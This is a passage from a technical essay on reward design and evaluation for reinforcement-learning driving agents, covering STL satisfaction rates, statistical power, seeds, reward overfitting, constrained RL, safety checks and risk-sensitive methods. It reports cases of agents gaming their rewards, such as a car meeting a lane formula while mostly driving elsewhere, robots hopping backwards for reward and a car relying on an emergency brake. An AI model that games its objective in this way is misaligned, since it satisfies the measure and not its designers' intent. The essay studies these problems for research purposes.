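The evaluation formulas cover 100 steps, but under the Farama Foundation's default settings an episode lasts 40 seconds with one decision per second, so it has only 40 steps. The researchers must have changed the episode length or the decision rate, or evaluated the formulas on incomplete episodes. The text does not specify the length of a step. If they fitted 100 decisions into 40 seconds, ten steps would last four seconds instead of ten, and a car would need six seconds in the right lane to satisfy φ_right.

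A crash can also end an episode before step 100, so the monitor has to evaluate a formula from an incomplete record. According to PyPI's *STLRom* page, which documents the monitor used by RLRom, the monitor computes an interval for the robustness, loosely following a published method. The interval contains every value the robustness could still take.

An example in Docs.rs' *mstlo 0.1.0*, the documentation for a different monitor, shows how this works. The requirement is that a quantity x stays above 5 for ten time units. After a first reading of 6, the robustness can be at most 1, with no lower limit because later readings may be much worse. After a reading of 3, it can be at most −2, so the requirement has already failed, although most of the ten time units are still to come.

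The monitor can reach a positive verdict early for φ_right and φ_fast, because once the car has completed sixteen suitable observations in a row, nothing later can make the formula fail. A car that drives at 30 m/s for long enough and then hits another vehicle therefore satisfies φ_fast. None of the formulas in the study includes a condition on collisions, so their satisfaction rates must be read alongside a separate collision rate.

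If the car crashes before it completes sixteen suitable observations, whether it meets the requirement depends on the convention used. Suppose a car starts in the right lane and crashes there after five steps. φ_right fails under a strict convention, because the car never completed the required stretch, but holds under a lenient one, because the car was in the right lane until the record ended. The researchers do not say in the text which convention they used. The difference matters most at the start of training, when cars tend to crash often.

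Under the strict convention, φ_right partly measures survival. A car that starts in the right lane and never leaves it survives the fifteen steps it needs in 46% of episodes if its crash risk is 5% per step, and in 86% if training reduces that risk to 1%. The satisfaction rate nearly doubles although the car's choice of lane has not changed. Fewer crashes could therefore explain some of the improvement that the researchers found at every setting. They are less likely to explain the differences between values of p_left, unless a harsher lane penalty also made the cars crash less.

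### Requirements as part of the design

The weaknesses of these formulas fit Gómez-Ruiz and colleagues' earlier argument, in their 2025 paper, that the designer's task includes the requirements as well as the system and its controller. Most work on STL and reinforcement learning takes the formulas as given and looks for the best policy. The researchers consider this risky because it is difficult to specify the right goal even in a simple language, and a trained policy may satisfy the formulas through unexpected and undesirable behaviour. They recommend repeated revision. The designer first trains an ordinary policy, then writes the intended goal as a formula and checks whether the policy satisfies it. Only then does the designer add formulas to the training, in response to the behaviour that the monitor has revealed.

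Their example goal for a cart that balances a pole, "eventually[0,400] always[0,100] pole up", shows why the revision is necessary. It has the same form as φ_right and the same weakness, because a cart that balances the pole for the first 100 steps and then drops it still satisfies the formula.

For the highway, a first revision could be "always[0,90] eventually[0,10] in the right lane". This formula holds exactly when φ_left never occurs during the 100 steps, so training and evaluation would have the same target. The car that keeps right for sixteen observations and then leaves for good would now fail, and the car that spends 94% of the time in the right lane would succeed. But the car that visits the right lane once every eleven observations would also succeed. STL has no operator for the share of time a car spends in a lane, so a designer would have to report that share as a separate metric.

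Neither version allows for a right lane full of slow traffic, where the designer may want the car to stay out of it longer than ten steps. A revision could require the car to return within ten steps only when the right lane is free. The designer would then have to define "free" using a distance ahead, a distance behind and perhaps a difference in speed. The default observation omits vehicles behind the car, so the monitor would need more data to check whether a return is safe.

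## What training curves can and cannot show

Researchers usually judge a change in a reward weight by its training curves, which plot a measured quantity against the amount of training. Many then keep adjusting the weight until the curves look right. How far this is justified depends on what the curves measure and how much of the difference between them is due to chance.

### Four kinds of curve

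| Curve | What it plots | Does it shift if the weights change but the driving doesn't? |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | Sum of all rewards per episode | Yes |
| Separate reward terms | The speed, lane and collision parts of the return | Yes, unless the program records them before weighting |
| Outcome metrics | Average speed, share of time in a lane, collision rate | No |
| Satisfaction rates | Share of test episodes in which a formula holds | No |

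Training maximises the return, so a return curve is useful for checking that learning is still making progress, but it is a poor guide to how the car drives. Suppose two cars train with a speed weight of 0.4 and no lane bonus. Car A has a collision penalty of 1, and car B has a penalty of 10. The table gives invented averages per episode, using raw rewards without discounting.

| Car | Training steps | Speed reward | Episodes with a crash | Return |
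|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 6.0 | 10% | 5.9 |
| A | 500,000 | 9.0 | 30% | 8.7 |
| B | 100,000 | 6.0 | 10% | 5.0 |
| B | 500,000 | 7.0 | 5% | 6.5 |

At 100,000 steps, the two cars have the same speed reward and crash rate, but their returns differ because B loses more for each crash. Car A's return then rises by almost half while its crash rate triples. A finishes with a higher return than B but crashes six times as often. If we score both cars with B's weights, B has the higher return, at 6.5 compared with 6.0 for A.

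*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a driving policy from expert demonstrations, partly in highway-env. Two of the methods had almost the same average return, 20.28 and 20.37, but 20.0% of episodes ended early with one and 9.3% with the other. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city traffic, the return of the paper's own policy kept rising until about 80 million training steps, although its score on separate validation scenarios levelled off at about 50 million. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping training curves separate from final results, which should come from tests under fixed conditions.

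Plotting each reward term separately can reveal trade-offs that are hidden in the total, which shows only their net result. Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, used PPO to train a car to turn left across oncoming traffic in the CARLA simulator. They plotted the total reward and its five terms: speed, lane keeping, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and a penalty of 25 for triggering an emergency brake. Early in training, the car mostly explored driving faster, and its reward for sideways acceleration dropped sharply. Later it found a compromise, and in one test it crossed the intersection well below the 25 km/h limit.

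Curves of this kind measure only what the reward includes. When Aksjonov and Kyrki removed the penalty for emergency braking and trained another car, it still learned to drive, but it relied on the emergency brake to stop for the oncoming vehicle. None of the four remaining reward terms penalized this as a safety failure. A collision curve would not have shown it either, because the brake prevented the crash.

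Satisfaction rates can capture requirements that extend over time, but they score each drive only as a pass or a fail, so a car that narrowly misses a requirement counts the same as one that falls far short of it.

### From a curve to a specification

Suppose a researcher changes a weight, sees a satisfaction rate rise and concludes that the change makes the car do more of what people want. The conclusion needs four premises:

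1. The formulas express what people want.
2. The test episodes represent the situations in which the car will drive.
3. The difference between the curves is larger than chance would produce.
4. The change in weight caused the difference.

A policy can satisfy a measure without doing what its designer meant. A car can satisfy the right-lane formula of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, for example, while spending most of the drive in other lanes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives more extreme examples from simulated robots. Of 67 policies that had learned to walk or crawl, nine earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force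 of over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the policies, and both had co-written the paper, but hopping backwards is clearly unnatural.

Test episodes may also leave out the situations that matter. If a dangerous situation arises in one episode out of 200, a test of 100 episodes will miss it about 61% of the time. Choosing scenes that look hard may not solve this. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, a kind of scene that a rule for ranking difficulty had rated easy. Testing in the simulator used for training also doesn't show how the car would behave in different traffic, or at the higher speeds that made Huang and colleagues' highway car crash much sooner.

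The last two premises can fail even in a perfect simulator with perfect formulas. Test results and training both vary by chance. A researcher may also have changed more than the weight, for instance by training the second car for longer.

### How many test episodes

If a formula holds in a true share p of episodes, the rate measured in n independent episodes has a standard error, or typical random error, of

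√(p·(1 − p)/n)

A rate of 50% measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of 5·√2, or about 7 points, so the measured rates must differ by 1.96 times that, about 14 points, before we can distinguish them at the 95% level. Near a rate of 90%, the threshold falls to about 8 points. With 1,000 episodes for each car, it is 4.4 points even at 50%.

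A study designed around this 14-point threshold would still miss many real effects. If the true difference is exactly 14 points, the measured difference will fall below the threshold about half the time. Detecting a true difference of that size in 80% of comparisons takes roughly 200 episodes for each car.

Rare events are harder to measure. A car that completes 100 test episodes without a crash may still have a crash rate near 3% per episode, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of avoiding a crash in all 100. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a slightly more cautious method. If an outcome occurs in none of 50 training runs, this method puts its probability at up to 7.1%. For none in 100, the upper limit is 3.7%.

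In highway-env, a 40-second episode at 25 m/s covers 1 km. A hundred episodes without a crash therefore rule out only crash rates above about one per 33 km. American drivers average 800,000 km per police-reported crash, so showing by the same method that a car does as well would take about 2.4 million km without a crash.

Choosing the best of several results biases the reported score upward. Suppose ten policies each have a 50% chance of satisfying a formula in any episode. If a researcher tests each one in 100 episodes, the highest of the ten measured rates will be about 58% on average. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which describes a system that searches for better training algorithms, shows this effect. On seven of nine tasks, the winning programs scored lower when the researchers retested them than they had during selection. Reporting the best checkpoint on a training curve introduces the same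 bias.

### How many training runs

Even a million test episodes would measure only one trained network. The network's initial values, the traffic it meets and the actions it tries all depend on a seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. Training again with the same reward but a different seed produces a network that drives differently.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a formula that separates these sources of error. In a simplified form, the standard error of an average satisfaction rate over k training runs, with n test episodes each, is

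√(s²/k + p·(1 − p)/(k·n))

where s is the standard deviation of the true rates from one training run to the next. If s is 10 points and the average rate is near 50%, the results are as follows.

| Training runs | Test episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 points |
| 10 | 10 | 6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 points |

Running 100 times as many test episodes barely reduces the error if there is only one training run. Spreading the original 100 test episodes over ten training runs almost halves the error, but requires ten times as much training.

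Reveron-Fonseca also measured these sources of error, using a task in which a program has to find a red ball in a small grid world. The experiment compared networks with and without memory, training 30 of each and testing every saved network again three times. About ten pairs of runs, with the same seed for both networks in a pair, were enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. Researchers often count a task as learned once two neighbouring points on the learning curve pass a threshold. Random variation between evaluations accounted for 76% of the variation in the results of this method, which would have needed about a hundred pairs to detect the same gap.

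Other recent work arrived at similar numbers. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with simulated robots, found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. They used ten seeds and 128 test episodes, and report reward and safety cost separately. With fewer seeds, a few failed runs can distort the average. In *RLDISCOVER*, on a task where a car must climb a hill, one program averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. Most runs reached the top, but two of the first three happened to fail.

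*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the seed produced learning curves that did not overlap. It also cites a 2021 analysis by Agarwal and colleagues of a benchmark based on Atari games, in which comparing average scores from five runs per game gave a false positive more than half the time. False positives are common in such comparisons because one of two equally good methods will nearly always have a higher average score.

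*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, accepts a single seed for measuring a quantity that varies little within a trial and that many samples can estimate precisely, but not for measuring differences between training runs. By that standard, 100 test episodes of a highway car can support a rough statement about the particular network driving it, but they can't show what a lane penalty does in general.

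Gómez Ruiz and colleagues do not report how many training runs their highway results come from, which is a serious gap. Even though all ten of their cart runs succeeded, the Wilson formula shows that this result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%.

### Tuning rewards on the curves

Researchers usually revise the weights after first choosing them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that eight groups of researchers explained how they chose their driving rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

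The article raises two objections to this. In principle, the reward defines the problem, so a designer should not change it to suit a candidate solution. In practice, the designer may fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. The final car often trains for longer than the trial cars did, and nobody has checked what the reward encourages over that longer training. Comparing algorithms on that reward later also favours the one used for tuning. The article accepts tuning an extra reward that only speeds up learning and is kept separate from the true reward. It also accepts correcting the reward when observed behaviour changes the designer's understanding of the task.

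Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested whether such overfitting occurs. Their task takes place in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The program's goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. The reward depends only on whether the program is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it.

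The researchers tried 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, ten times each, and ranked them by how many steps the program spent without hunger throughout training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. With one reward, the program spent roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99, but 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8.

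A second experiment used four algorithms, including PPO and a form of DQN, trained on 107 rewards written by experts. The rankings for PPO and DQN had almost no correlation, with a tau of −0.04. The closest pair, PPO and a similar method called A2C, had a tau of only 0.25.

They also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward for the task in an hour. Only 47% submitted a reward whose best policy was right for every placement of food and water. Most rated how good each situation was and paid little attention to how rewards add up over time. For example, one participant's reward made standing at the water and drinking forever the best policy.

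Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. This figure uses a broad definition, which counts a participant as overfitting if any reward they had discarded beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms, by a margin equivalent to only four steps per 200-step episode. The rank correlations are stronger evidence, though they come from one artificial task and partly measure how fast the program learned. Some of the disagreement between discount factors is also expected, because the discount factor affects which policy is best, as it does in highway-env. This means a penalty tuned for DQN at a discount factor of 0.8 may be a bad choice for PPO at 0.99.

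Language models can now do this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a system called Eureka, in which a language model writes eight reward functions and a training program produces a policy from each. The language model then revises the best reward function using data on how each of its terms changed during training. In one round on a button-pressing task, the eight policies had success rates from 0% to 89%. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the revisions mostly adjusted weights. Automation makes it easier to run many trials, which also makes it easier to select a result that was good by chance.

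### The case for revising a reward

People often can't tell what is wrong with a reward until they see the behavior it produces. *SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for finding and fixing such problems. Regulators write safety rules in signal temporal logic (STL) and check 100 recorded drives against them. The designers use the results to change the reward and retrain the model, and the regulators then check 100 new drives. The researchers tried one cycle each on a car in the video game *Mario Kart* and a small wheeled robot, both trained with PPO.

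| Rule | Drives that satisfied it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Car stays below the speed limit | 30% | 83% |
| Car returns to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Car finishes the lap within 1,100 steps | 86% | 100% |
| Robot ends sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Robot reaches the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot moves away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

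For the car, the designers increased the penalty for long stretches off the track and added one for speeding. They also weakened the penalty for slow laps, which had encouraged the car to break the speed limit. All six improvements are too large to be explained by chance variation over 100 drives. But each comparison involves only one model before the change and one after it, so the results don't show how reliably the changes would help again. They also don't show which of the car's three changes helped, because the designers made them all at once.

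The robot's improvement is harder to attribute to the reward. Its first version trained for only 500 episodes, and the researchers describe it as not well trained. The revised version trained for a few hundred more, so the extra training may explain part of the gain. Training a control robot for just as long with the old reward would have separated the two effects.

The procedure worked for someone who only wants a better car and may not care which change produced it, at least on the track where the researchers tested it. All 100 drives took place on one empty track under the same conditions and differed only through the policy's own randomness. The worst case also did not improve. The lowest robustness for staying on the track was −19 both before and after, so the remaining 1% of drives included a failure as bad as any earlier one. This result illustrates why *Deep Reinforcement Learning*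 recommends reporting worst cases alongside averages for safety-critical tasks.

A designer can also correct a reward by pointing out bad driving instead of rewriting the formula. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) tested this in highway-env in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*. They started with a reward for speed and safety that had no penalty for changing lanes, and imagined a user who dislikes more than two lane changes in five steps. After every 10,000 training steps, the user sees the car's ten best drives, marks the bad stretches and gives the car's sideways position as the reason. The program then makes thousands of variations of each marked stretch, keeping the sideways position and randomising everything else. A second neural network learns from these to recognise the unwanted behaviour, and its output is used as a penalty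 in the next round.

After 50 rounds, the car changed lanes about as rarely as one trained with the correct reward from the start. This took about 123 marked stretches, averaged over three training runs. The researchers plotted lane changes because returns hardly differed between cars trained with the correct reward and those trained with the wrong one. They attribute this similarity to normalisation.

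A simple rule stood in for the user, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with inconsistent human judgement. The method also still requires trial and error, because the new penalty has its own weight. Of the three values the researchers tried, only the largest, 2, reduced lane changes enough within 50 rounds. A curve of lane changes also can't show whether the corrected car crashed more often.

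### Testing one change of weight

A researcher could test whether a larger lane bonus keeps a highway-env car in the right-hand lane by raising the bonus from its default of 0.1 to 1.2. The default is too small to keep the car behind slow traffic. Once the bonus exceeds 0.9, however, following a vehicle at 22.5 m/s in the rightmost lane earns more per second than passing it at 30 m/s in the next lane, so a bonus of 1.2 should have a visible effect.

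1. Before training, write down the prediction, the main measure (the share of time in the rightmost lane) and the smallest difference that would matter, say 10 points. List average speed and collision rate as further measures. Reveron-Fonseca recorded such a plan before the first run.
2. Run a small pilot with seeds that the main test won't use. The number of pairs needed to find a difference of d points in 80% of attempts is about 7.85·(s/d)², where s is now the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs. If s is 11 points, ten pairs are enough. If it is 15, the test needs 18.
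3. Train the pairs, using the same seed for both bonuses within each pair. Keep the algorithm, discount factor, normalisation setting and number of training steps the same throughout.
4. Test the final network from every run, not the best checkpoint, in the same 200 traffic situations. None of these should have played a part in training or tuning.
5. Reduce each run to one number per measure, take the difference within each pair and calculate an interval from those differences. The 4,000 test drives are not 4,000 independent pieces of evidence about the bonus.
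6. Watch some of the drives, especially the worst ones, and repeat the test in denser and emptier traffic.

Suppose the larger bonus changes the time in the rightmost lane by 12, 25, 8, 19, −3, 30, 15, 22, 5 and 17 points in ten pairs. The average is 15 points and the standard deviation is 9.9. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 3.1 and a 95% interval from about 8 to 22 points. The bonus very probably increases time in the rightmost lane, but the effect could be slightly smaller than the 10 points the researcher had set as worthwhile. With only one pair, the researcher might have seen a gain of 30 points or a loss of 3.

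The other measures need intervals too. If collisions rise from 4% to 5% of episodes and the interval for the change runs from −2 to +4 percentage points, the test has not shown that the larger bonus is safe, because the crash rate may have doubled.

Training would take the most time. Twenty runs of 500,000 steps would take almost nine days on one laptop at the pace of the Farama Foundation's example script, though a larger machine can run several at once. If the researcher adjusts the bonus based on the results, the next test needs new traffic situations, because the original 200 have become part of the tuning. To support a claim about the bonus beyond one algorithm and discount factor, the researcher would also have to repeat the test with others.

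## When one penalty size is not enough

As the collision penalty is raised, the car may drive the same way over a wide range of values and then change abruptly, and there may be no penalty that produces the compromise the designer wanted. Other methods set a limit on crashes, combine the reward terms differently or restrict the car's actions. Each still requires the designer to choose some numbers.

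### Why behaviour can jump

Suppose training can produce only three policies, and each policy's score is its speed score minus b times its crash rate, where b is the collision penalty.

| Policy | Speed score | Crash rate | Score at b = 4 | Score at b = 8 | Score at b = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 6% | 0.26 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Fast | 1.0 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

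The fast policy earns the most reward at every penalty below 8, and the cautious policy earns the most at every penalty above 8. Raising the penalty from 1 to 7 doesn't change which policy is best, but raising it from 7.9 to 8.1 cuts the crash rate from 10% to zero and the speed score by four fifths. The middling policy is never best, because it beats the cautious policy only at penalties below 5, where the fast policy is better than both.

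A designer who wants a 6% crash rate can do better than the middling policy by using the fast policy in 60% of episodes and the cautious one in 40%. This mixture has the same 6% crash rate but a higher speed score, 0.68. The missing middle policy therefore matters only if the designer rules out mixing, perhaps because the car should always respond to the same situation in the same way. The choice of algorithm can also rule out mixing, since a trained DQN policy, unlike a PPO policy, never chooses actions at random.

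Even if a policy can mix fast and cautious driving, the penalty can't set the proportions. At a penalty of exactly 8, every mixture scores 0.2, and at any other penalty one of the two pure policies scores highest. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) makes the same objection to weighted sums of speed and crashes. The best policies for a given set of weights lie on a straight line in a plot of speed against crashes, and a car company cannot control where on that line its policy falls.

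The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy beats on one goal without doing worse on another. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) explains that a weighted sum of the goals can reach every point on a front that bulges outwards but may miss parts of one that bends inwards. Without mixing, the three policies form a front that bends inwards at the middling policy.

Even on a front without inward bends, behaviour can change unevenly as the penalty rises. Suppose the best achievable speed score is √(10 × crash rate), up to a crash rate of 10%. The best crash rate for a penalty b of 5 or more is then 2.5/b². Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowers the crash rate from 10% to 2.5%, but raising it from 10 to 15 lowers it only to 1.1%. A researcher who tested penalties of 10, 20 and 30 would miss every policy with a crash rate between 2.5% and 10%, which is most of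 the range. *SURF* (2026) describes this as the solution moving along the front at varying speed as the weight changes, and chooses weights that space the solutions evenly.

### Setting a crash limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states how many crashes are acceptable and leaves the size of the penalty to the training program:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ limit

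If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else costs nothing, the expected cost without discounting is the crash rate per episode. A common way to solve this problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable collision penalty. The program trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, and regularly updates λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured crash rate − limit))

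The penalty rises when the car crashes more often than the limit allows and falls when it crashes less often. *How to Learn from Risk* (2022) describes several driving and safety methods that work this way, including a version of PPO with a changing multiplier.

With the three policies and a limit of 6%, the multiplier λ starts at zero and the fast policy scores highest. Its crash rate is 4 points above the limit, so λ rises until it passes 8. The cautious policy then scores highest, and its crash rate is 6 points below the limit, so λ falls again. The rises and falls cancel out if training uses the fast policy for 60% of the updates and the cautious one for 40%, which is the same mixture as before. The average crash rate over training then equals the limit, but the network saved at the end is either the fast policy or the cautious one, depending on when training stops.

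*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, demonstrates this on a small mathematical problem whose front bends inwards. Fixed penalties reach only the two ends of the front, and a plain multiplier keeps oscillating. An augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty for breaking the limit, converges to the compromise, but only if the weight on that penalty is large enough.

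The multiplier's step size also needs tuning. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) identifies overshooting and oscillation as the usual problems with multipliers, and says they lead to poor policies and unstable learning. Crash rates are also hard to estimate when crashes are rare. If the limit is 1% and the car's true crash rate is 2%, about 40% of batches of 100 episodes contain no more than one crash. After those batches the multiplier stays the same or falls, even though the car crashes twice as often as the limit allows.

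A limit of zero is also a risky default. As *ReLOAD* (2023) explains, the measured cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier can only rise, and the task reward has less and less influence on training. A car that can stop may then learn to stand still. In highway-env, where the lowest target speed is 20 m/s, the penalty would keep growing as long as the car had any crashes.

Unlike a penalty, a crash limit has the advantage of meaning the same thing whatever the speed reward or the traffic. But the limit applies to the average over the training episodes, so a car can meet a 1% limit and still crash in half of its drives on one kind of road, if that kind of road is rare enough.

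### A limit that can change after training

Ordinary constrained training fixes the cost limit in advance, whereas Carrara and colleagues give the policy its limit, or budget, as an input. A reward-conditioned policy is similar but takes a set of weights as input. After training, the designer can make the car more or less cautious by changing the budget.

The network estimates two quantities for every action, the future reward and the future cost. The program plots the available actions as points, with cost on one axis and reward on the other, and keeps those on the upper edge. If the budget falls between two neighbouring points, the policy chooses between them at random and takes the costlier action with probability

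p = (budget − lower cost) / (higher cost − lower cost)

If the fast and cautious policies were single actions with costs of 0.10 and 0, a budget of 0.06 would give p = 0.6, so the policy would choose fast driving 60% of the time. No fixed penalty could select this mixture. The policy also sets the next step's budget along with each action, so it can use more of its budget where taking risks brings the most reward.

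Carrara and colleagues tested the method on a spoken dialogue system and on driving in highway-env, whose creator, Edouard Leurent, is one of the paper's two lead authors. They started training episodes with randomly chosen budgets so that the car would experience both cautious and risky driving. They also proved that their update rule lacks the property that normally guarantees convergence in Q-learning, so although it converged in their experiments, it may not elsewhere. The method also requires the network to predict costs accurately, because a budget of 1% means little if the estimates are off by several percentage points.

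Highway-env includes a task intended for this kind of training. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.two_way_env*, the car drives behind slower vehicles on a two-way road and can overtake by using the left lane, which carries oncoming traffic. It earns up to 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for being in the left lane, and the collision penalty is zero. The settings include a constraint on the left lane, but the published code never calculates a cost from it. Unless a user adds that calculation, the task rewards the car for driving towards oncoming traffic, and the only consequence of a crash is lost future reward.

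### Priority orders and risk penalties

A designer could instead rank the goals and consider a lower one only when two policies tie on everything above it. If safety came first, the cautious policy would beat any policy that ever crashed, even one that drove five times as fast and crashed once in a million trips. Ranking safety first therefore has much the same effect as setting a crash limit of zero.

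*Balancing Progress and Safety* describes a compromise that uses a priority order only to set the weights. Progress and avoiding risk have a weight of 1, driving style has 0.25 and comfort has 0.0625, so each level counts a quarter as much as the one above. The researchers place progress near the top because a car with little reward for progress may learn to stand still. The result is still a weighted sum, and behaviour can jump when a weight changes. With this order, one base number replaces several choices of weight, but the researchers hand-tuned the weight for events that end a drive, settling on 50.

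The reward's risk penalty grows as the car gets too close to another vehicle. It accounts for how far the car would travel if the vehicle ahead braked hard and the car reacted late. The penalty signals danger much more often during training than crashes alone would.

The researchers trained cars in CARLA, with and without this penalty, to drive through intersections without traffic lights at speeds up to 6 m/s. In the lightest traffic, the penalty reduced collisions from 35.5% to 19.6% of drives but increased the share that left the road from 0.2% to 7.3%. In the densest traffic, it reduced collisions by about 24 percentage points but increased the share that left the road from zero to 12.8%. The increase in drives that left the road therefore offset about half of the reduction in collisions. The share of successful drives still rose by 9 to 15 percentage points.

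The penalties for the two outcomes don't explain this shift, because leaving the road is penalized by 50 points and a collision by 25 to 50, depending on speed. The car may have left the road while steering away from other vehicles to avoid the risk penalty. Designers who add a risk penalty should therefore check for every type of failure, not just collisions.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In a weighted sum, enough speed can make up for any amount of tailgating. If the designer instead multiplies the speed reward by a quality factor between 0 and 1, poor driving reduces the reward for speed. Full speed with a factor of 0.4 earns 0.4, while half speed with a factor of 1 earns 0.5. Doubling the speed increases the reward only if it reduces the factor by less than half.

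Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, used such a reward to train a planner from recorded drives. They multiply progress along the route by six factors, for staying on the road, lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. Comfort can fall no lower than 0.5 and the other factors no lower than 0.1, so their product is always positive, and slow or clumsy progress still earns more than standing still. Factors that could fall to zero would remove that incentive, because a small improvement would earn the car nothing extra.

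The reward is a product minus penalties for nearly leaving the road or nearly colliding. If the car crashes, −5 replaces the reward for a 3.2-second stretch. If perfect driving earns 1 point per step, its long-run value at the study's discount factor of 0.99 is 100 points. A crash therefore lowers that value by up to about 105 points, only 5 of which come from the explicit penalty.

Selim and colleagues did not compare this reward with an additive one, so their results don't show whether multiplying helped. Compared with pure imitation, training with the reward raised four of six benchmark scores and lowered two, mostly by less than the variation between saved networks. Their full method scored higher on five of the six, but it kept the car close to the interactions seen in the recordings. The designer still has to choose how fast each factor falls and where it stops. For example, the time-to-collision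 factor varies between 0.5 and 3 seconds.

### Checking each action

A safety check blocks dangerous actions instead of discouraging them with a penalty. In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019) added one to a car they trained with double DQN on a simulated three-lane highway. The gap to another vehicle had to exceed 15 metres plus the distance the car would close in three seconds, so a car closing at 8 m/s needed more than 39 metres. If the gap was too small, the check could replace the chosen action with braking or cancel a lane change.

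The program also stored each blocked action as if it had caused a collision, so the network could learn from the mistake without a crash. The car learned to drive in about 2,000 episodes with the check, but without it, training never produced a decent policy and always ended in collisions. When the researchers trained the finished policy for 30,000 more episodes, the check intervened less and less often but never stopped, so such a policy still needs the check after training. They suspect the remaining interventions come from errors in the network and the rigidity of the rules.

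*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) derives its limits from braking distances. The gap must be large enough that the car could still stop if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as possible. If both vehicles can brake at 5 m/s², a car at 30 m/s behind one at 22.5 m/s needs about 39 metres plus a fixed minimum gap. An emergency manoeuvre is always available, so the check never leaves the car without an action.

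They also explain that a Q-learning program that blocks unsafe actions on the road must exclude them from the training target too. This target includes the value of the best next action. If blocked actions still count, the network learns to expect rewards the car can never collect, and the resulting policy is worse.

De Cooman and Suykens still use a weighted sum for following distance, speed, lane position and keeping right. Using weights for these goals is sensible because a small error in the keep-right weight matters far less than an error in the collision weight. The safety rule must be tuned instead, by choosing a minimum gap, a braking rate and assumptions about other drivers. Large margins can stop the car from overtaking at all, while small ones may fail when another driver behaves unexpectedly.

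### Choosing by the worst outcomes

A designer can also make a car more cautious without changing its reward or blocking any action. Toadere did this in highway-env with QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts 50 possible returns for each action, from worst to best, instead of only the average. Ordinary QR-DQN picks the action with the highest average over all 50, while the cautious versions average only the lowest 10% or 40%.

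For instance, suppose overtaking earns 10 points nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, while staying behind always earns 7. Overtaking averages 9 points overall and 7.5 over its worst 40% of outcomes, so a car that maximizes either average overtakes. Over its worst 10% of outcomes, overtaking averages 0, so a car that maximizes that average stays behind.

Toadere trained each version five times for 50,000 steps on a three-lane road and tested every network in 1,000 episodes per setting. The table gives the collision rate, followed by the average return.

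| Test setting | Ordinary QR-DQN | Lowest 40% | Lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lanes, as in training | 15.4%, 31.2 | 8.7%, 31.7 | 5.7%, 31.4 |
| Four lanes | 5.2%, 32.6 | 2.7%, 32.4 | 4.4%, 31.7 |
| Aggressive traffic | 25.0%, 28.3 | 20.1%, 28.8 | 13.0%, 29.6 |
| Denser traffic | 86.8%, 15.6 | 83.9%, 16.1 | 84.6%, 15.5 |

On the training road, using the lowest 10% cut collisions by almost two thirds without reducing return. The difference in collisions is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably real, though each version had only five training runs. The result for the lowest 40% is less certain. The similar returns also show that the default reward does little to distinguish between these cars. On four lanes, the ordinary version had the highest return even though it crashed about twice as often as the version that used the lowest 40%.

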